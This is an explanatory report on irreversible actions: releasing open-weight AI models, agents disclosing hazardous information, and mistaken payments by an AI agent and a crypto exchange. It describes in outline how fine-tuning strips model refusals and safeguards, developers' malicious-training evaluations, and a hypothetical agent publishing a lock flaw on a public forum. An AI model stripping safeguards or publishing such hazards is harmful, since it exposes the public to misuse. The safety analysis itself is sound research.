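Publishing an AI model's weights can't be undone or tried on a small scale first. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

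### Why nobody can recall the weights

If a published model turns out to give criminals dangerous help, the developer can remove the files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same. This makes the model harder to find, but copies already downloaded keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some users download a model several times, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many copies to trace.

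People who run those copies can remove the developer's safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Someone running their own copy can leave out the filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues found that even safeguards designed to resist tampering failed within several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. People have already shared thousands of text models with the safeguards trained away. A company may also weaken the refusals without noticing when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents.

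The largest models are harder to tamper with because few people have the computers to run them, let alone train them. But Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

The developer can't see how people use or modify the weights after release. It can't notice a pattern of abuse or close an abuser's account, because there are no accounts. A repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it, and a person who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The original developers can't stop people from using the models this way.

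With a hosted model, users send their requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. According to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can then still update the filters, monitor how people use the model, withdraw a user's access or shut the system down. OpenAI relied on this control when it rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. By contrast, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access once it had released the weights.

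A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while its weights stay secret. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. If the weights were stolen, the model would be as irrevocable as an open one, even though its developer had not decided to release it.

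### What a developer can try first

A developer can delay an irrevocable release and learn something in the meantime. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its text generator GPT-2 to produce misleading text in bulk, so it released progressively larger versions of the model. It released the smallest, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), in February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each release was irrevocable and open to anyone, but releasing the smaller versions first limited how capable the public copies were until November.

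This approach shows what strangers do with copies they can alter, but only copies of weaker models. If a model becomes useful to a fraudster only above a certain size, months of harmless use of the smaller versions are poor evidence about how the largest will be used.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made the full Kimi K3.1 Pro model available to use before releasing its weights. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October 2026 that anybody could use the model through its apps and programming interface, and promised the weights by 4 November. The company met that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that the weights were on Hugging Face. The twelve days in between gave outsiders time to test the model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, cited rankings by the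 testing firm Artificial Analysis a day after the launch.

Before these tests began, Moonshot had publicly promised to release the weights. It may have been willing to postpone if the results were bad, but a public promise makes that harder. Users also tested the hosted model with Moonshot's refusals and settings in place. They could try to persuade it to misbehave, but they couldn't retrain it, so the twelve days revealed little about the copies people would make after the release.

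Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in more steps. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then a wider group got hosted access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software. Zhang cites Mythos as a case in which a developer decided against public release because of a model's cybersecurity capabilities. Trusted defenders can find out how good a model is at discovering weaknesses in software. But they are a poor guide to what an attacker would try, because the developer picks them for being unlike attackers, and because they also use the hosted version rather than the weights.

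A hosted fine-tuning service is the closest thing to a trial of modified copies. Customers submit their own training examples, and the developer keeps the resulting model on its servers. Casper and colleagues think that a developer using such a service as a step towards open release would usually leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse, and that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. However, an attacker who expects the weights in two weeks has a reason to avoid the service, because they can wait and then work unobserved. The service also covers only fine-tuning, while somebody who holds the weights can edit them directly or merge them with those of another model.

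Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model so that users run some of its layers and the developer's servers run the rest. The developer could still cut off users' access. But attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how hard that would be for a large model.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

If outsiders can't test modified copies of a model before its release, the developer can make and test some itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published it, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe the model as released, which a determined attacker would alter before using.

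They imagined an attacker who understands how to train models, can collect specialist data and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but cannot build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and it still answered ordinary science questions about as well as before. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking, with 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

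They compared the results with those of three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

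Training the model for hacking improved it very little. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. It still scored below o3 on every test. None of the models completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while studying software in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

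OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from these tests that even the maliciously trained model did not reach the High level. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision.

OpenAI also examined whether the release would make open models in general more dangerous. On three of the four internal biology tests, the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss scored close to at least one existing open model, and on the fourth it was clearly ahead. The other models had not had the same training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Zhang takes the same finding as a sign of how urgent the question of open release has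 become.

The study can't establish the worst case in its title. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further training on the biology texts they had removed might have made the model more capable. They also had only the methods of 2025, while an attacker who keeps a copy of the weights until 2028 can use the methods available then. If the developer repeats the tests in 2028 and finds that the model is more dangerous, it can't recall the copies.

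### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to comment on the experiments before the release. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

For its review, METR saw an early draft, a description of the training data and preliminary results from another model, o4-mini. It could propose only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight.

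Some of the advice changed the tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, all except one on finding errors in laboratory procedures. METR therefore expected that test to weigh heavily in whether a model counted as High, and asked OpenAI to train the model harder on similar material. OpenAI added a set of procedures with deliberate errors. It also reran all the models on a corrected version of the test, because an earlier version had overstated their performance.

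METR mainly criticized OpenAI for not publishing clear criteria for what counts as High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered model compared with o3, but not how far either was from the threshold. They also can't rule out that a company moved a threshold after seeing the results, and in this case it would be too late to correct the decision.

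METR also notes a kind of misuse that the review did not cover. A biology start-up with more money than the imagined attacker might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which others could then misuse without needing the same resources.

The study had gaps, but Casper and colleagues knew of no other developer of a leading open-weight model that had reported such malicious training before release.

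### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Attackers can train away a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents on areas of biology that people could use for weapons as well as medicine. A program flagged documents that contained suspicious terms. In one version, a second program then checked part of the flagged text more closely, to keep harmless biology documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and even the two-step version used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

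The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed topics, with no visible loss in other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still resisted substantially, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the best of those later safeguards but did not improve the filtered models' performance on the removed topics.

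This is a large improvement on a very low starting point. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a million dollars, who could afford roughly 10,000 times as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing, since other researchers spent over $200,000 producing the harmless stand-in material and test questions used in this experiment.

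O'Brien and colleagues also found a simpler weakness in the filtered models, which made good use of a passage containing the answer when given one. A second safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes harmful material, made the models less able to use such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. An attacker who can find the right passage may hardly need the model, but experts search better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has properly tested how much a large model's own knowledge helps it to find and use such passages.

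It is uncertain how far these results apply to the models that cause most concern. The models in the experiment had about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion, and they answered only multiple-choice and similar questions. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several sets of biology texts, yet the model knew about as much biology as its general ability would suggest. Halving may not be enough, because a fact that appears in twenty documents will probably still appear in the ten that remain. Knowledge of hacking may be even harder to filter out, because defenders need to know much of what attackers know.

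### Rules for deciding on a release

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model, whose risks would stay acceptable even if people removed its safeguards or trained it for harm. For a yellow model, Tse and colleagues recommend limiting access, for example to vetted researchers or approved users, while the developer considers whether to release the weights. The developer should hold back a red model. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the remaining measures are outside the model, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order.

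Some argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because nobody monitors how people use an open model and its developer can't control who uses it. The safe level of capability also depends on how well a society could withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable after hospitals or software companies have improved their defences.

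The framework gives no numerical formula for combining these considerations and leaves the decision to an overall judgement. That is understandable, but it gives developers as much discretion as METR objected to at OpenAI. As a modest remedy, Zhang proposes that developers write down before testing which attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Readers could then see, for example, that a reassuring result applies to a lone amateur with a month to spare but not to a well-funded group with three years.

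### What openness offers

Withholding a model's weights means losing real benefits. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. With the weights, outsiders can also check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. Tse and colleagues add that a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere, and that speakers of smaller languages can adapt a model to their language even if its developer never considered doing so. They also expect openness to spread power over AI among more companies and countries.

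Some of these benefits exist because the release cannot be undone. A hospital that has built its records system around a hosted model depends on a company that may raise the price, change the model or close. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights, it can keep using the same model whatever the company does.

Restricted access can preserve some of the benefits of open weights. A university team could study a model's weights under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would gain from what it found. But the hospital needs its own copy, and so does a security team that wants to run a model inside its own network during an attack. Bengio and colleagues give the dangers a good deal of attention, but still think the benefits are important enough that policymakers should try to secure them.

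### How much one more release adds

A common argument for publishing a model is that similar models are already available. Its advocates judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what is already possible. If criminals can download an equally capable model today, they argue, withholding a new one protects hardly anybody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Tse and colleagues accept that the added risk is minimal when an open model only reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get.

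Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how the argument works in practice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot then gave each model tasks that required exploiting real software flaws and measured how many it could solve.

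| Model | Public weights | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Yes | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | No | 90.5% |

By this measure, the released model added nothing beyond DeepSeek's model, while the uncut version would have raised the best open score by 4.8 points. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot made its cuts during that further training. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could try to add the training Moonshot left out, and the uncut version shows that such training works. A fair estimate of the marginal risk would compare what attackers could turn each model into.

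The result also depends on the starting point. K3.1 Pro solves 47.7 percentage points more of the tasks than K3, which Moonshot had released only in July. DeepSeek's release had made that increase look harmless. So one developer can move the baseline for all the others, even with a release they consider too dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can build up into a large one, although each looks acceptable on its own. Suppose every developer may exceed the best existing open model by up to d points on some test of dangerous ability. After n releases, the best score can have risen by

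n × d.

With a limit of 4 points per release, ten releases could raise the score by 40 points without breaking the rule. The individual increases may not be detectable, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in some of their scores was several points wide. A developer could honestly report each time that it had found no clear difference.

Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute risk as well. A fixed limit, such as a score of no more than 60% on the test regardless of what other models can do, would eventually stop the series. It would also forbid a release that adds no risk because someone else has already crossed the limit, which will seem pointless to the developer. But without a fixed limit, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

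The marginal risk of releasing a model has to be measured against what an attacker could really use instead. A hosted model of equal ability is not a full substitute for an open one, because its provider can notice abuse and close the account. Two open models with the same score can also pose different risks if one is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. The argument that a release adds little risk is strongest, and is a good one, for a close copy of a model that is already public.

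### When an agent reveals something dangerous

Dangerous information spreads much as weights do, and an AI agent can release it with a single message. *Information Hazards*, a 2011 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the subject its usual name. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. If an agent publishes a false rumour, a correction can at least in principle repair the damage, but a correction can't help if the agent publishes an accurate report of how to break into a building.

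Suppose a lock manufacturer's agent is studying complaints and discovers a simple trick that opens one of the company's most popular locks. It asks about the trick on a public forum for engineers. If the post contains the exact steps, it creates what Bostrom calls a data hazard. If it mentions only that a trick exists, it may still create an idea hazard, since a burglar who knows that a lock has a weakness will look for it more patiently. If somebody described the trick years ago in a manual that nobody reads, a link to the manual creates an attention hazard, because it saves burglars the search.

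Attention hazards weaken the argument that information is safe to release because it was already public. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the documents their filter had removed, although the documents came from existing collections of text. Gathering scattered documents in one place is useful, including to attackers. Wallace and colleagues similarly described their malicious training only in outline and kept the resulting weights private.

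The harm from a disclosure depends largely on whether the principal can make the information worthless before others use it. A leaked password loses its value when the owner changes it, which may take a minute. If a flaw in a lock is leaked, the manufacturer can design a new part, but replacing it in 200,000 doors may take years. A leaked medical diagnosis stays true whatever the hospital does.

### Why deletion does not undo knowledge

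If the manufacturer deletes the agent's post after ten minutes, that limits the damage but doesn't undo it. The forum may already have emailed the text to its subscribers, and search engines or automated archives may have copied it. Even if the company deleted every copy, a reader who had forgotten the details would still know that the trick exists and roughly where to look.

Deleting information can even make matters worse. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea may persuade an adversary that it is valuable. An engineer who skimmed the post without much interest may wonder why the manufacturer removed it so quickly.

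Nobody has a method for deleting knowledge from people, and deleting it is difficult even in an AI model, whose developer can change every number in it. Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete knowledge from models, have tended to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. They also report that other researchers broke the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

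The manufacturer could have disclosed the flaw in stages if the agent had sent its finding to the design department first. The company could then have told a few large customers in confidence, changed the part, and published a warning once most of the locks were safe. None of these disclosures could be undone, because people can't unlearn what they hear, but staging them would give the people who can repair the locks a head start over burglars. Nobody can know how burglars would use the information until they have it. The choice becomes much harder if the company decides that a repair is too expensive. If it stays silent, 200,000 households remain exposed to anyone who finds the trick independently, but a public warning would reach burglars on the same day as the households.

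## Large payments and mass messages

People can return money, unlike information they have learned, so a firm that pays the wrong person may get its money back even if it can't reverse the payment. Its chances depend largely on who keeps the record of the payment and how quickly the recipient can move the money elsewhere. Two mistakes in February 2026, one by an AI agent and one by a person, ended very differently for these reasons.

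### An agent that gave away all its tokens

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, ran an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, the software that Summer Yue had used to sort her mail. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, describes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* giving the agent a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and permission to do whatever it wanted. Strangers created a cryptocurrency token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged online.

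On 22 February the agent's session crashed, and Pash started a new one. The agent could read its old conversations and resumed the habit, but none of its notes mentioned the tokens it already held. A user then asked for 4 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $320 in total, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it. ChainCatcher puts the transfer at 52,439,283 tokens.

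Some reports attribute the transfer to a misplaced decimal point instead. According to Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026), the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. This would mean the intended amount happened to be almost exactly a thousandth of everything the agent owned, a remarkable coincidence that Pash's explanation doesn't require.

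The reports also give different values for the tokens. Pash puts the loss at roughly $450,000 and COIN360 at $441,780, while Sikder and the agent, in a post that ForkLog reproduces, put it at about $250,000. COIN360 reports that the token's price later rose from $0.0038 to $0.011. The tokens were worth about $199,000 at the first price and $577,000 at the second, so the published figures probably come from different moments. Because there were few buyers, the recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth, according to Sikder.

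Nobody reversed the transfer. The publicity increased trading in the token, and the agent earned fees on each trade, which brought its wallet to over $300,000 by the end of the day. But nobody could have counted on those fees when the agent sent the tokens, so they don't make the transfer reversible.

### 620,000 bitcoins that did not exist

The other mistake happened on 6 February at Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. An employee paying out about 620,000 won in prizes, a little over $400, entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, though Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* summarises an analysis by South Korea's central bank, which found that the error changed only Bithumb's internal ledger of customer balances and moved no bitcoin on the blockchain.

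According to the company's timeline in Hwang's *Bithumb*, it made the error at 7:00 p.m., noticed it at 7:20, began blocking accounts at 7:35 and finished at 7:40. It then took back 618,212 bitcoins, or 99.7%, by correcting its own ledger. Customers had already sold the other 1,788, which the company covered with its own assets.

Early reports put the number of recipients at either 249 or 695. If 695 people had received 2,000 bitcoins each, as some reports said, the total would have been 1.39 million, not 620,000. The Asia Business Daily's *They Promised 2,000 Won, but Hundreds of Billions Landed* offers the likely explanation. About 700 people had bought a "random box" in the promotion, but only about 240 had opened theirs and received a prize. The lower number also fits the total, since 249 recipients would have averaged about 2,490 bitcoins each and some prizes were larger than the basic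 one.

Digital Today values the payout at 60.76 trillion won, using a price of about 98 million won per bitcoin. The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026) gives roughly the same value, over $43 billion. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* gives 56 trillion won, which implies a price of about 90 million won. Bitcoin passed through that price on Bithumb as it fell that evening. An early report of 260 billion won, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Crypto exchange Bithumb mistakenly hands out $195M in Bitcoin to users* (2026), can't be right for the whole payout because it would buy only about 2,650 bitcoins. None of these sums measures what could have been lost, because sales of just 1,788 bitcoins helped push the price on Bithumb down from 98 million won to 81 million, and the exchange could not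 have delivered more coins than it had.

The recovery did not reverse all the losses. The central bank estimated that other customers lost about 1 billion won through panic selling or automatic sales triggered by the price drop. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, reports that Bithumb paid about 2.5 billion won in compensation. It had promised customers 110% of their losses, plus 20,000 won to everyone who was logged in at the time, which may explain why it paid more than the estimated loss. Some recipients refused to return what they had sold, and in April The Block reported that Bithumb had asked a court to freeze accounts holding the last 7 bitcoins.

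Bithumb also had some luck, because by its account none of the coins had reached an outside wallet. If a customer had withdrawn bitcoins during those 40 minutes, the exchange would have sent real ones from its holdings and could not have taken them back, just as Pash could not recover the tokens.

### What the Korean regulator found

Bithumb's chief executive told parliament that the company had left out an existing approval step when it upgraded its systems, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). Asked whether the same mistake could have credited 10 million bitcoins, he said it could in theory. Bithumb compared its ledger with its real holdings only once a day.

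Other exchanges shared Bithumb's weakness. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports on inspections of South Korea's five largest exchanges. Three of them compared their ledgers with their holdings once every 24 hours, and the regulator found no adequate preparations for halting trading when the two disagreed. It now requires a comparison every five minutes and an automatic halt after a large mismatch. Exchanges must also block payouts whose unit or quantity differs from the plan, have a third party cross-check payments that staff enter by hand, and require more approvals for larger sums.

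A check every five minutes would probably have revealed the error by 7:05, 15 minutes before Bithumb noticed it. But the check would still have come after the payout, and some customers might have sold within those five minutes. Comparing the payout with the plan would have stopped it before any customer received bitcoin.

### When a payment becomes final

The 2012 *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, from central banks and securities regulators, describes final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" and says every payment system should define when it happens. Until then the payer may be able to withdraw the payment, but afterwards the payer needs the recipient's cooperation or a court to get the money back.

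A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, and a payment becomes final when those computers can no longer replace the part of the ledger that contains it. For Bitcoin, finality is a matter of probability. Satoshi Nakamoto calculated in the original Bitcoin paper (2008) that an attacker with 10% of the network's computing power has about one chance in 4,100 of replacing a payment once the network has added six blocks, which takes about an hour.

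Solana payments become permanent much faster. According to Alchemy's *Solana Alpenglow*, a payment used to be "confirmed" after about half a second, with a small chance of reversal, and permanent after about 12.8 seconds. Solana changed its method in October 2026, and RPC Fast's *Solana Alpenglow is live* (2026) reports that payments now become permanent in 150 milliseconds. Even under the old method, Pash would have had to notice the mistake within 13 seconds, and no bank or company had the authority to stop the transfer.

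The banks on both sides of a transfer can at least ask for the money back. In the United States, under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a sender generally needs a bank's agreement to cancel an order that the bank has already accepted. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender can cancel it only in certain cases, such as an unauthorised payment, a duplicate or a payment to the wrong person.

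The recipient of a payment is not always entitled to keep it, even when the sender cannot reverse it. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on an interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and accidentally sent them about $900 million of its own money. Some lenders refused to return roughly $500 million. A federal court ruled in their favour in 2021. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, two years after the payment, and found that Citibank was entitled to the money.

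Bithumb's customers are in a similar position. Bizhankook's *How Likely Is Bithumb to Recover the 'Misallocated Bitcoin'?* explains that in 2021 South Korea's Supreme Court acquitted a man who had kept bitcoin sent to him by mistake, because bitcoin didn't count as property under the law on embezzlement. Lawyers still expected civil claims to succeed. Bithumb had announced the size of the prizes, so the winners could hardly have believed that 2,000 bitcoins were theirs.

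Card payments give the payer the most protection. A US credit card holder normally has 60 days from the first statement showing an error to dispute it in writing, and the bank may then take the money back from the shop. Disputes cover goods that never arrive, but not the buyer's own mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong printer and the shop delivers it, the buyer has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

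The law on mistakes by AI payment agents is unsettled, and Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". US rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against unauthorized payments. They generally don't protect a customer who gives a bank card to a relative if the relative then spends too much, unless the customer has told the bank that the relative may no longer use it. If courts treat an AI agent like the relative, the customer bears the loss. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, software agents can also form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

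After the Bithumb error, South Korea's Financial Services Commission proposed making exchanges liable for losses from their data-processing errors even when they are not at fault (*FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts*, 2026). The proposal might cover errors by an agent that works for an exchange, but it would be much less likely to help a customer whose own agent sends money to a stranger.

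### Caps and test payments

A principal who can't rely on getting a payment back can limit how much money becomes final at once, most simply with a spending cap. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had refused any transfer worth more than $500, the agent could not have sent 52 million tokens in one transfer, whichever valuation is right. The wallet has to enforce the cap, because an agent that loses track of its balance when a session crashes could lose track of a spending limit in the same way.

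The cap should cover total spending as well as each payment, and it must use the right unit. The Bithumb employee typed the correct number but the wrong unit, so a limit of one million units per promotion would have allowed the payout. A limit of one million won, applied after converting every currency to won, would have blocked it. Bithumb's chief executive admitted that the company had failed to set up a separate account for event payouts. If such an account had held only 620,000 won, and the ledger had blocked payouts above the balance, the employee could not have credited anybody with 2,000 bitcoins.

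A small test payment can catch a wrong account number before the full amount is sent. Suppose an agent has to pay a new supplier $80,000 and gets one digit of the account number wrong. The agent first sends $100, and the firm asks the supplier whether the money has arrived. It hasn't, so the firm corrects the number and has lost at most $100.

Now suppose a fraudster has sent the firm a forged invoice in the supplier's name. The agent pays $100 into the account on the invoice, the fraudster confirms that it has arrived, and the agent sends the rest. If each mistake has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss without a test is

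0.01 × $80,000 + 0.01 × $80,000 = $1,600.

With the test it is

0.01 × $100 + 0.01 × $80,000 = $801.

A $100 test payment removes nearly all the risk from a wrong digit but none of the risk from fraud. It may even increase the risk of fraud if staff take the confirmation as proof that the supplier is genuine. It is safer for staff to call a phone number from an old contract instead of the one on the invoice. The real supplier would then tell them that the $100 had not arrived, though the call, not the payment, would expose the fraud.

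A test payment also doesn't check the amount of the main payment. Lobstar Wilde could have sent one token, seen it arrive and still sent the other 52 million. Bithumb had a test account among the prize winners, and the central bank found that an employee discovered the error by looking at that account. But Bithumb had paid it at the same time as everybody else. If the employee had paid the test account first and checked the balance, the mistake would have affected only the company.

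### Instalments and escrow

The firm can also pay the supplier in eight instalments of $10,000, one before each delivery. If the supplier disappears, the firm loses $10,000 instead of $80,000. This works only if the firm learns something between payments, so eight instalments on the same afternoon would be no safer than a single payment. The instalments should also be similar in size. If the last one is $60,000, a dishonest supplier has a good reason to behave well until then. Honest suppliers may object to instalments because they have to wait for their money, and some will charge more.

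In escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have met agreed conditions. The firm pays $80,000 to a lawyer, who passes it on once the goods have arrived and an inspector has approved them. This stops the forged invoice that got past the test payment, because the fraudster has no goods to deliver, but the firm also has to make sure that the lawyer is real. Escrow doesn't protect the firm from a defect that appears six months later, since the lawyer's payment to the supplier is as final as any other.

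On a blockchain, a program can hold money in escrow, as a lawyer would. It can easily check whether another payment has arrived on the same blockchain, but it can't inspect a crate of machine parts. Somebody has to enter what is in the crate, so the safety of the payment depends on that person's reliability.

### How long a cancellation window should be

A cancellation window is a fixed delay between ordering a payment and its taking effect. Suppose errors come to light after 20 minutes on average and the time follows an exponential distribution, meaning that an error that is still hidden is equally likely to come to light in any given minute, however long it has been hidden. The share of errors that people notice within t minutes is then

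1 − e^(−t/20).

For a 60-minute window this is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. People also need time to act after they notice a mistake. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice its error and another 20 to block the accounts. If stopping a payment takes 20 minutes, a 60-minute window leaves 40 for noticing the mistake.

| Length of window | Errors caught if people can stop the payment at once | Errors caught if stopping it takes 20 minutes |
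|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 63% | 0% |
| 40 minutes | 86% | 63% |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 86% |
| 120 minutes | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The exponential assumption is optimistic because in many firms some errors appear quickly and others only when an accountant checks the books at the end of the month. If a fifth of errors are slow to appear, even a firm that can stop payments at once will catch only about 76% of all errors in the first hour (0.8 × 95%), and a second hour will add less than four percentage points.

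Some errors are noticed only because the payment has gone through. Pash learned of the mistaken transfer when strangers who had seen it tagged him online. If the wallet had held the tokens for an hour, the strangers would have seen nothing, and the hour might well have passed without anybody looking. In cases like this, a person, or at least a program, has to check the payments during the delay. At Bithumb, a delay would have worked even without such a check. The prizes would have appeared in the accounts, but if the winners had been unable to sell or withdraw them for an hour, the company would have finished blocking the accounts with 20 minutes to spare.

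South Korean exchanges already delay withdrawals to combat fraud. MEXC describes holds of 24 to 72 hours on new users' funds, with exemptions that each exchange defined for itself. According to TodayOnChain's *South Korea Tightens Crypto Withdrawal Delay Exemptions*, exempt accounts accounted for 75.5% of phishing losses between June and September 2025. This shows that a delay offers little protection if the people it is meant to stop can easily get around it. The figure can't be used to estimate how much fraud the delay prevents, partly because criminals presumably sought out exempt accounts. The new rules should reduce exemptions to about 1% of users.

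Delaying payments can also cause problems. A firm can usually pay a supplier an hour later, but if a deposit is due in ten minutes, the same delay would make it miss the deadline. The firm could exempt urgent payments from the delay, but fraudsters often claim their invoices are urgent.

### Writing to one per cent first

An agent can divide and delay messages in much the same way. Suppose it is about to email 500,000 customers about a sale, and the link in the email is broken. It first sends the email to a random 1% (5,000 people). If 2% of recipients normally click within an hour, the firm expects about 100 visitors. When none appear, the firm repairs the link, sends the corrected email to the other 495,000 customers, and sends a short apology to the first 5,000.

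This no longer works if the first readers pass the message on. Let r be the average number of new people to whom each reader forwards it. If r is below 1, a mailing to n people eventually reaches about

n ÷ (1 − r).

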